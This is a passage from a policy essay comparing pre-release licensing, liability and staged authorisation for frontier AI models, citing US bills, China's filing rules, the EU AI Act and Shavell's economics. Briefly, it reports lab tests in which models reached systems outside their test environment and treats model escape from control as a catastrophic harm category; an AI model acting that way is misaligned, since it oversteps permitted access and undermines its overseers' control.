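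| FRONTIER Act, original | Release of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for the largest developers | The results of risk assessments; for the largest developers, also adequate control of catastrophic risk | The developer, with licensed outside verifiers for the largest | Release can go ahead once the developer publishes its report |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Advanced models | No binding federal safety standard | Outside verifiers assess, and the government must act to block | Release can probably go ahead |
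| American AI Security Act | First release or substantial change of a covered model | Whether the model could enable serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological threats | The NSA, using access and information from the developer | Release can go ahead after the deadline |
| Anthropic's draft | A very large model from one of the biggest developers | A near-term risk of catastrophe | The Commerce Department, to a federal judge | Release can go ahead |
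| Jayapal's framework | Release of a high-risk system | Safety in an isolated government test facility | The developer | The system stays unreleased |

A shortage of government testers would have opposite effects under these proposals. Under the MONITOR Act or Jayapal's framework, a backlog would keep models off the market. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days, and perhaps 30 more, to review a model. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the agency missed its deadline. This protects developers from officials who delay a decision to avoid blame. It could also reward a developer for answering questions slowly, unless the deadline were paused while the NSA waited for answers.

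The SAFE AI Act's sponsors want companies to carry more of the burden of proof. Maloy said that companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Until then, companies could mostly release systems without showing this first, and the government would have to show an emergency to stop them.

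Anthropic's draft goes furthest in putting the burden on the government. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to show a judge in Washington that a model poses a foreseeable and imminent danger before the judge could halt it. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control, and involve casualties or damage above the thresholds in the original FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that the judge would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators, and thinks the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. In his essay six weeks later, Amodei asked for stronger regulation, with mandatory tests and a government power to block training as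 well as release.

The stated reasons for these bills are almost entirely about harm. Schiff acknowledged in October that AI could bring great benefits as well as great harms, but he called for oversight only to limit the harms. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that he distrusts voluntary promises because a company that takes more care than its rivals risks falling behind. Hashim and colleagues report no benefit test in the MONITOR Act or the SAFE draft, and news accounts of the American AI Security Act and Jayapal's framework describe only tests for danger. Benefits do figure in the original FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, but neither would require the developer to prove them before release.

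### China's filing system

China has required checks before the release of public chatbots since August 2023. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Legally, this is a filing, but in practice companies wait for the authorities to accept it before they launch, so it works much like a licence. The measures do not apply to a company that builds or uses a model without offering it to the public in China.

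*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical standard from February 2024, sets out what the company has to test. It lists 31 risks, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination and breaches of trade secrets. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a list of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a list it should answer.

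The 5% limit is a small test of usefulness within a safety regime. Without it, a company could pass with a model that refused nearly everything. Any regulator that tested only for danger would have the same problem, although American developers have a commercial reason not to release such a model.

By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed China's filing process, so a state can run such checks at scale without shutting down its industry. This gives only limited support to licensing frontier models, because checking a chatbot's answers to a list of questions takes much less work than finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The Chinese system also shows that a government can define "safety" to include political obedience. Liberals who favor a safety-only test because it keeps officials out of questions of value therefore also need a narrow list of harms set in law.

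### How benefits return through "acceptable" and "unreasonable" risk

The original FRONTIER Act requires outside verifiers to assess whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Verifiers therefore have to weigh a model's benefits as well as its risks.

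Suppose two models each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an epidemic that would kill a million people, which is an expected loss of 100 lives. One would probably save 500 lives by speeding up medical research, and the other would only write advertisements. Under this definition, the first could be acceptable and the second probably would not be, even though they are equally dangerous.

The comparison also counts all of a model's anticipated benefits but only its catastrophic risks, so the advertisements would count as a benefit while the losses of fraud victims would not count. The act does not require good evidence of the benefits either. A developer must publish the model's intended use and its assessments of catastrophic risk before or at release, but it does not have to show that anyone will be better off. The verifiers, who must report at least every six months, would therefore have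 to assume some figure for the benefits or rely on the developer's forecast.

Under Anthropic's draft, benefits would instead come up when a judge decides whether to halt a model. The judge would have to consider the harm that halting it would do to the developer, its users and the public, and much of that harm would be lost benefits. Hashim cites Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who notes that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm to the public from leaving the model in use.

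Like "acceptable", the word "unreasonable" can bring a model's benefits into a safety test. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophic harm, according to a legislative committee's analysis, *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025). American lawyers would interpret that phrase using negligence law. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law, calls a risk unreasonable if it outweighs "what the law regards as the utility of the act". A court that used this definition would have had to weigh the model's benefits against its risks.

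European lawmakers argued over the same question when they wrote the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as programs that rank job applicants. The European Commission's draft told developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable, because a developer can nearly always reduce a risk further at some cost. They preferred the European Parliament's version, which added a reasonableness standard that allowed a comparison of costs and benefits. They pointed to EU law on medical devices, under which risks must be acceptable "when weighed against the benefits to the patient". The final AI Act requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable" but has no similar phrase about benefits, so the developer must decide what makes a risk acceptable.

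For frontier models, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closer to a pure safety test. A developer that signs the code promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic (large-scale) risks acceptable. It must define risk levels in advance, based mainly on what a model can do, and leave a margin for error. The developer could still consider benefits when setting those levels, but it could not later justify a dangerous model by its usefulness.

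*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains why it is hard to leave benefits out altogether. A risk threshold states how much risk is too much, for example by limiting how far a model may raise the chance of a cyberattack that does a given amount of damage. Whoever sets the figure has to consider what people would lose if it were lower. The paper argues that regulators have the best claim to set such thresholds. Because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, it recommends that companies use risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds, which are easier to test, and base decisions on those.

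British safety regulators have long used numbers in this way. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive suggested that an industrial activity should not expose any member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. It treated a chance below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, people may have to live with a risk to secure benefits, provided the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. Officials considered the benefits of industry when they chose the upper limit, but an operator may not exceed it even if it proves that its own plant is unusually useful.

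A safety-only test makes most sense when the state considers the benefits once and sets a risk limit, as under British radiation law, so that the regulator only has to apply that limit to each model. If the law requires only that risk be "acceptable", the regulator may end up comparing benefits and harms for every model, without the evidence that an open net-benefit test would have required.

The AI companies' own rules leave similar room for judgement. In the 2024 and 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to keep catastrophic risks "below acceptable levels". In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. How much risk Anthropic accepts therefore depends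 partly on its rivals. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but does not quantify "sufficiently". Meta is the most open of the three about benefits, stating in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 that it considers them alongside the risks.

### Whether danger is easier to measure than benefit

The safety-only position assumes that a regulator can measure danger fairly well. A trial of whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology shows how difficult that can be. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or only the internet. The novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. In the AI group, 5.2% completed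 the workflow, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, a rough calculation puts the models' effect on the success rate anywhere from a fall of about nine percentage points to a rise of about six, so the models might have been useless or might have nearly doubled the rate. Other results suggested that they may have helped somewhat. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

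A larger trial would narrow the range, but it would be slow and expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part. Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, by which time developers had released stronger models. The NSA could not repeat the trial in a 30-day review, so it would have to rely on quicker evidence, such as written biology questions. The trial gives reason to doubt that high scores on those questions translate into success in the laboratory.

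Tests that run entirely on computers don't need volunteers, but their results can also be hard to interpret. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026 METR published three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not consider the figures robust. If a law had required extra safeguards above a certain time horizon, GPT-5.6 Sol could have been above the limit on one figure and below it on another. The regulator would have had to choose a figure or rule against whichever side had the burden of proof.

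Measuring danger and measuring benefit often require the same kind of trial. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helped beginners do laboratory work, and the same design, with different tasks, could test whether it helps trainee technicians make a vaccine. That trial would need just as many people and take just as long. Testing for danger is easier mainly because the regulator knows in advance which few tasks to try. To test for benefits, somebody would first have to choose the tasks, and then decide how much success at them should count in favor of a model that people will use for thousands of other things.

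## The case for releasing first and assessing afterwards

Tests before release take a long time, are often inconclusive, and cover only a few of the things people will do with a model. Supporters of releasing first would therefore let a developer put a model on the market without waiting for test results, see how people use it, and rely on courts and existing agencies to deal with anyone who causes damage.

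### What people learn by using a model

When Bayer began selling aspirin as a painkiller in 1899, nobody knew it could help prevent heart attacks. An American doctor noticed the effect around 1950, and the FDA did not approve aspirin for this use until 1985. Doctors also took until about 1980 to link aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can kill children. A regulator in 1899 would have had no reason to test for either effect.

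A frontier model has far more uses than aspirin, and its users know things about their work that the developer and the regulator don't. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* mentions models that match patients to clinical trials, detect fraud and find security flaws. Once a model is available, thousands of organisations can try it for such purposes. An official assessing it before release would have to guess which of these experiments will succeed. But people also discover harms by using the model, so somebody has to suffer a harm before anyone learns of it.

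The essay appeared in the newsletter *Out of Control* after Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said in spring 2026 that the administration might require advanced models to be "proven safe" like drugs. Adam Thierer, Neil Chilson or both presumably wrote the essay, since it refers to their 2023 article with the words "We wrote".

The essay treats delay as a harm in itself. The public blames officials for approving a drug that kills people, but hardly anyone blames them for the patients who die while a good drug waits for approval, so officials are too cautious. The essay also compares the 10 to 15 years a drug typically takes from discovery to registration with the 10 to 15 months for which many AI models stay current. This comparison exaggerates the delay a licence would cause, because most of those years go on laboratory work and clinical trials. The FDA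 aims to review a standard new drug in about ten months.

The American AI Security Act would allow at most about 60 days for a review, roughly a seventh of the life of a model that lasts 14 months. That delay is a real drawback, but tolerable if the review prevents serious harm. A trial of benefit could outlast the model, so delay is a much stronger objection to a net-benefit test than to a short safety test.

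### Who gains from a gatekeeper

Thierer and Chilson argue against a new AI agency in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They argue that a separate agency makes sense only if it brings together expertise that others lack. Engineers can share knowledge of how models work, but deciding whether the police should use one takes different knowledge from deciding whether a music app should. Dozens of existing agencies know these fields. They say an agency with power over every use of AI would be regulating the whole economy, and they call it "a shadow legislator".

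This objection, too, is stronger against a benefit test than against a safety-only test, because the same few specialists in biology and computer security can examine every frontier model for safety.

Thierer and Chilson also expect established companies to capture the agency, so that it serves them instead of the public. The companies that help write the first rules could make compliance expensive for rivals. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic can afford compliance much more easily than a start-up can. According to an essay in Law & Liberty, investors would hesitate to back a company that might fail to get a licence.

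Recent bills reduce this problem by covering only very large models. A company that can afford to train one can probably afford lawyers. Waiting would still hurt a new company more than an established one, because OpenAI can keep selling its existing products during a review, while a start-up with a single model would have nothing to sell.

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, worries more about political pressure. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), he cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War over limits on military use of the company's models. With the power to delay all of Anthropic's commercial releases, the government could have pressed the company much harder. This risk is a good reason to write narrow criteria into any licensing law and let developers appeal to a court. It is also a reason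 to limit emergency powers, which officials could abuse in the same way.

Castro compares AI models to publications, which the United States has long refused to subject to government approval in advance. American lawyers call such approval a prior restraint, and courts seldom allow it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, so a law requiring a licence to release weights might survive a challenge. Even if courts treated models as speech, they might not forbid licensing altogether. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court said that a state could require approval for films only if the censor decided quickly, went promptly to court and carried the burden of proof. Under a similar ruling on AI, Congress could not choose who must prove what.

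### What existing law can do

Thierer and Chilson propose instead to examine each use of AI separately. Policymakers would ask whether competition, reputation and existing agencies already control its risks, and would fill any serious gap by strengthening the agency that knows the industry. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order the recall of a defective car, for example, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive products.

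Their proposal allows some approval in advance. The FDA could still review a program that diagnoses cancer, even though the developer had released the underlying model freely. But the proposal gives no agency clear authority over the underlying model. If a chatbot helped people make a weapon, it is unclear whether the car regulator or the drug regulator could withdraw the chatbot.

Lyons relies on lawsuits and reputation instead. He expects each lawsuit to show which abilities and designs cause injury, and industry standards to develop from the results. As evidence that developers already police themselves, he cites Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its Mythos model from the public. The company had found that Mythos could discover and exploit security flaws, so it gave selected firms access first to let them repair their systems. The law mainly has to deal with less careful developers,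 and Anthropic's restraint is weak evidence of what they would do.

### Shavell's four conditions

The economist Steven Shavell worked out when the threat of lawsuits controls a risk better than safety rules do. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem*, Shavell (2005) explains that a company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would go ahead only if its benefits exceeded the expected harm. In theory, then, liability makes each developer apply a net-benefit test to itself, and no official has to measure anything. The test is imperfect because the developer counts only its own profit, so it may hold back a model whose main benefits would go to other people.

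Liability stops working well if the developer expects to pay for only part of the harm. Let *p* be the chance of an accident, *H* the harm, *q* the chance that victims sue and win, and *A* the most the developer can pay. Society's expected loss is *p* × *H*, but the developer's is *p* × *q* × (the smaller of *H* and *A*).

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $2 billion. If the developer can pay at most $200 billion and victims have an even chance of winning in court, the developer's expected loss is only $100 million. It would save money by not buying a $500 million safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard would be worth four times its price to society.

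*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) compares liability and regulation on four conditions.

The first condition is who knows more about the risk. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which makes sense if the company understands the danger best. A frontier developer knows how it trained a model, what its private tests found and what each safeguard would cost. For most everyday failures, this condition therefore favors liability. For risks involving weapons, it often favors regulation, because the government has classified information about attackers and their methods.

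Lyons argues that no government can certify a model as safe because even its developer cannot predict everything it will do. If so, the threat of a lawsuit will not lead developers to take the right precautions either. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed tests in which models reached systems outside the test environment.

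The second condition is that the company can pay. An essay in Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic plans to raise more than $100 billion by selling shares, at a valuation near $2 trillion. A company of that size could pay for an accident that caused $1 billion in property damage, the threshold for a catastrophic risk in the original FRONTIER Act. It could not pay for an epidemic that killed millions, and its shares would lose much of their value as soon as the victims sued. A university laboratory that publishes weights might not be able to pay for even a modest accident. Liability therefore suits most accidents caused by large developers, but the worst disasters and the poorest developers require regulation.

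Third, Shavell asks whether anyone will sue. The parents of a child who died after long conversations with a chatbot have the transcripts and know which company to blame. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let such a claim against Character.AI proceed. But a pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudulent letter cannot tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one. Even if she could, the developer would argue that the fraudster caused her loss. This condition favors regulation for harms that are widely spread or hard to trace, although the safety-only bills in Congress mostly ignore those harms too.

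The fourth condition is administrative cost. Courts act only after somebody is hurt, whereas a licensing agency has to examine safe models as well as dangerous ones. This favors liability for the thousands of firms that build products on top of AI models. It matters much less for frontier models, since only a few companies make them and a safety test costs little compared with training. Long trials of benefit would cost more, which would strengthen the case for liability.

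The four conditions support releasing first for ordinary damage caused by a rich and identifiable developer, and checks before release for the largest disasters. Shavell similarly concluded that the law should leave typical accidents mainly to liability and directly constrain activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. He thought a legislature could use liability and regulation together. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) assumes that the regulator does not know how dangerous each company is, so any single standard is too strict for some and too lax for others. Combining a moderate standard with liability usually works better, because the most dangerous companies then have a reason to do more than the standard requires.

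Lawsuits can also discourage innovation. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that courts make mistakes, and that companies may stay out of a market if they cannot predict whom the courts will punish. Setting safety standards in advance and protecting companies that meet them from some or all liability can help. A start-up might therefore prefer a clear test before release to an unpredictable jury afterwards, a possibility that Thierer, Chilson and Lyons do not consider.

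### American rules that leave release to the developer

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for early government access to some models but gives the government no power to block their release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

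The order excludes mandatory licences, which limits what agencies can do under it, but Congress could still pass a licensing law. Other parts of the order follow the release-first approach more directly. They tell agencies to strengthen their own computer systems, set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, and ask prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

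The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme misses developers that stay out, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. But companies may feel that they have little choice about taking part. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), the security executive Trevor Horwitz says that participation can become "an unofficial requirement", since customers may ask why a developer skipped the review.

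The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September, relies on the companies to check themselves. Mascellino describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
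- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

On 3 December, the companies met members of the administration's AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. They also promised minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committees meet by then. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). The accord creates no legal duties, and a company could release a model without breaking any of the accord's rules even if an auditor found a serious fault.

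State laws go further because they are binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The largest developers must also publish their methods for managing catastrophic risk, summarise the results of their assessments, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives the state no general power to block a release.

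*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but waiting may allow serious harm. SB 53 makes companies produce evidence that legislators can use later, and lets the government check some of it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. These laws also make liability more effective, because a victim's lawyer can use a company's published promises and incident reports.

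The federal government may undo some of this. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 solely to challenge state AI laws. If it successfully challenged the disclosure rules, developers would be just as free to release models, but courts and legislators would have less evidence of the results.

### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

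Under the EU AI Act, a developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a general-purpose model, but it does have duties before release. If the model poses systemic risks, the developer must evaluate it, reduce those risks, protect it from theft and later report serious incidents.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. Where necessary, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU or require the developer to withdraw or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before August, the Commission depended more on cooperation. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the Commission needed an agreement with Anthropic to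 get access to Mythos.

The EU imposes duties on developers before release and lets the Commission block a model afterwards. A developer can launch while officials are still deciding, so their delay hurts it less than it would if it needed a licence. The Commission has to find the danger and justify its action, and it may not get the evidence in time. Its power, like any order to withdraw a model, has little effect once the developer has published the weights.

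### Damage that nobody can pay for

The main objection to this approach, made in the Common Dreams essay, is that insurance, bonds and compensation funds depend on a company being able to pay for harm after it happens, and no payment can make up for a catastrophe that kills millions. The essay concludes that frontier developers should need a licence, with independent tests before deployment. Supporters of liability can answer that liability law also exists to prevent harm, and that it can make developers careful even if victims never receive full compensation.

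One way to do this is to require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell explains that companies with more to lose take more care, but that a minimum also excludes some companies whose activities would do more good than harm. For AI, it would exclude the start-ups and university laboratories that opponents of licensing want to protect. Even the richest company could not hold enough to cover the harm in the worst cases.

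Compulsory insurance would let a smaller developer pay a premium instead. An insurer that could see how carefully the developer worked would charge less for better safeguards. If the insurer could not see this, Shavell warns, insurance could make the developer less careful, because the insurer would pay for its mistakes. Insurers normally set prices from records of past claims, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes.

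If the law forbade release without insurance, an insurer could also block a model by refusing to cover it. The developer would then have to prove safety before release, but to a private company instead of a public agency. Insurance has not replaced licensing for nuclear power either. American reactor operators must contribute to an insurance system that covers about $16 billion per accident, but they still need a licence, and federal law caps their liability.

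Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks when a smaller accident reveals them. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of damage and its developer could pay only $200 billion, the unpaid part of the expected loss is $1.8 billion. If the same fault also had a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $10 million accident, a court could award $18 billion in punitive damages when that accident happened, which would add the missing $1.8 billion to the developer's expected liability.

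The proposal gives developers a reason to prevent disasters that would bankrupt them, but the court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that had not happened. A licensing agency faces the same difficulty. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and here they would be 1,800 times as large. If the first accident was the catastrophe, there would be no earlier, smaller case in which a court could order the developer to pay punitive damages.

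Emergency powers do not depend on anyone's ability to pay. The US government used one to impose export restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* accepts "rapid response to concrete threats", so even firm opponents of licensing allow the state to act before a court has found harm. A government that can switch off a hosted model within hours has less need to approve it in advance, if officials notice the danger before the damage is done. Neither condition holds for open weights that help someone make a virus, because people will already have copied the model and the first sign of danger may be an outbreak.

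Castro would reply that an American licence could not prevent this either, since people could download a similar model from abroad. He would instead focus on repairing insecure software, which would help no matter who built the attacker's model. That is good advice for cyberattacks, but repairing software offers no protection against a biological virus. Even for cyberattacks, a licence could give defenders extra months to prepare whenever foreign models were behind American ones.

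## The case for staged and conditional authorisation

A regulator can let sixty hospitals use a model, then look at the results before deciding whether to allow general use. Supporters of staged authorisation think this avoids much of the conflict between demanding proof in advance and waiting for damage. A developer doesn't have to prove everything at once, because each stage of access produces evidence for the next.

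Under staged authorisation, the evidence required rises with the number of people exposed to the model. A developer might need only tests in a sealed network and protection against theft before its own engineers use the model. It would need results from earlier users before releasing the model to the public. If the authorisation is also conditional, it lapses unless the developer meets stated duties, such as finishing a study by a set date.

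Staging also softens the effect of an inconclusive result. Under a single licence, unclear evidence means that either nobody gets the model or everybody does, depending on who bears the burden of proof. With several stages, the model can stay at its current stage while the developer collects more evidence. The developer keeps its existing users but still has to prove its case before moving to the next stage.

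Staged and conditional authorisation does not necessarily require the developer to show a benefit. A law could require only that the risks remain acceptable at every step, and the more detailed of the two main designs does roughly that.

### Five phases in *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the procedure by which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration and divides a model's life into five phases. The developer needs the agency's agreement to move from each phase to the next.

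In the first phase, the developer reports how much computation it plans to use. If the figure is above 10^26 operations, the model enters the full process. The agency can also require the full process for a smaller model with an unusual design.

Before training, the developer applies for a training authorisation. In the application, the developer describes the model and its data, sets out a timetable, predicts what the model will be able to do at several points during training, and explains its safety measures and the security of its data centres. A board of independent experts and agency officials checks these claims and grants or refuses permission to train.

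The board can use the predictions to learn during training, because a developer can save a copy of the half-trained model and test it against them. If the results fall outside the predicted range, the developer must revise its forecast, and the board can pause training if the model is far more capable than expected. Developers have a reason to forecast honestly, since overestimating a model's capabilities means paying for security they don't need and underestimating them risks a pause.

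While the model trains, the agency and the developer also agree on a list of requirements for release and an experiment to test each one. The FAA's requirements for aircraft are exact. Emergency lights, for example, must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. *Certified Safe* offers no such list for AI and suggests that early versions rely on general principles. It therefore explains who would decide and when, but not what a model would have to do to pass.

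After training, the developer runs the experiments and the agency repeats a sample of them, preferably without saying in advance which ones. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can change it or ask for a narrower release. If the model passes, the board issues a card that states where and how the developer may deploy it, and any other deployment is illegal.

In the last phase, the developer keeps testing the model, reports incidents and admits inspectors. The agency can fine the developer, or suspend or revoke the certificate. The certificate needs no regular renewal, because *Certified Safe* expects newer models to overtake the certified one quickly. Once the developer has earned the certificate, the agency would therefore need a reason to end it.

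The requirements at all these gates concern safety and security, not benefit. Most of the gates come before anyone outside the company has used the model. The board could write a small first release into the deployment card but doesn't have to, so the public might still get the model in one step.

*Certified Safe* supports its design by citing the FAA's record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That count excludes two crashes abroad, in 2018 and 2019, of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. The crashes killed 346 people. Even a good agency can certify an unsafe aircraft, and the harm was limited because regulators around the world still had the power to ground the 737 MAX, and did so.

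### Approval gates in *Safe before sale*

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) relies more on evidence from use. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and studied how the FDA handles the riskiest medical devices. The report proposes that the regulator begin with light approval requirements and strong disclosure duties, then tighten the requirements as it learns from each application.

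| Step | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out | Does it ask for benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of training | Plans for a large training run, with documents on the data and safety precautions | The regulator receives the notice but need not approve it | Early warning and advice | No |
| Trials | Outside audits, attacks by expert testers, and perhaps small-scale use under supervision | The regulator and outside auditors | Evidence for market approval | No |
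| Market approval | All earlier results and the company's own tests | An AI regulator, with advice from independent experts and the public | Permission to offer the model widely | No, mainly safety |
| High-risk use | An assessment of the particular use and evidence on agreed end points | The regulator for that sector, such as health or energy | Permission for that use | Yes, efficacy |
| Monitoring | Incident reports, complaints and inspections | The developer and the regulator | Continued use, restriction or retirement | No fixed test |

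The institute gives the example of a program that allocates doctors' time according to the symptoms patients describe. The AI regulator would already have approved the underlying model, so the health regulator would not have to examine the whole model and should be able to approve this use more quickly. It would still want evidence similar to a clinical study's, perhaps gathered by observing the program at work.

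This division puts the question of efficacy where someone can answer it, but the scheme does not amount to a net-benefit test. Uses outside the high-risk sectors would face no efficacy test.

The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests a faster route to authorisation for models with "demonstrably promising potential", for instance in scientific discovery. This would give developers a reason to study benefits even though the law wouldn't require it. However, the regulator would have to judge the promise early, when the evidence is weakest. A model that speeds up biology research may also be the one that most needs a slow review.

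The institute admits that many of its interviewees may already have favored the FDA's approach. It also does not settle whether a regulator could recall a model as the FDA recalls a device, which matters a great deal to a scheme that allows models to be released before the evidence is complete.

### A hypothetical model at four gates

Suppose a developer has trained a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding and repairing software flaws, and keeps it on its own servers. Suppose also that the law requires evidence of both benefit and harm at four gates. All the figures below are invented.

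| Gate | Benefit evidence to enter | Harm evidence to enter | Permission expires | Rule for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use by 500 staff | A written claim about whom the model will help and how to measure it | Tests in a sealed network, and an outside check on security | After 4 weeks | The model enters any system it has no permission to use |
| Vetted users at 60 hospitals and water companies | At least 80% of its repairs to the developer's own software work | Complete records of internal use, with no unauthorised action | After 8 weeks | One repair shuts down an essential service |
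| Capped public access for 300,000 accounts | Organisations with the model repair more flaws than those without it | No serious incident among vetted users, and outside testers fail to get help with attacks | After 12 weeks | Investigators confirm one serious attack that relied on the model |
| General access | Public users also repair more flaws than people on the waiting list | A misuse rate below a limit set in advance | After 12 months, unless renewed | Misuse stays above the limit for two weeks, or a catastrophic danger appears |

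At the vetted-user gate, the regulator picks thirty of sixty organisations by lottery to get the model at once, and the rest wait eight weeks. In that time, the first group repairs 50% of its serious flaws within 30 days and the waiting group repairs 35%. If results typically vary between organisations by about 20 percentage points, the model's effect is plausibly between about 5 and 25 points. The developer has shown a benefit and can apply for the next gate.

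If the difference had been only 5 points, the range would have run from a loss of 5 to a gain of 15, so the developer would not have met its burden of proof. The regulator could then renew the permission for the same organisations while the developer gathered more results.

Evidence about rare harms accumulates slowly. When nobody in a group of *n* users has a serious incident, statisticians put the highest plausible rate at about 3 divided by *n*. If 3,000 employees of the first thirty organisations use the model without a serious incident, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. If 300,000 public users also had none, the highest plausible rate would fall to 1 in 100,000. Even at that rate, there would be 1,000 serious incidents if 100 million people then used the model.

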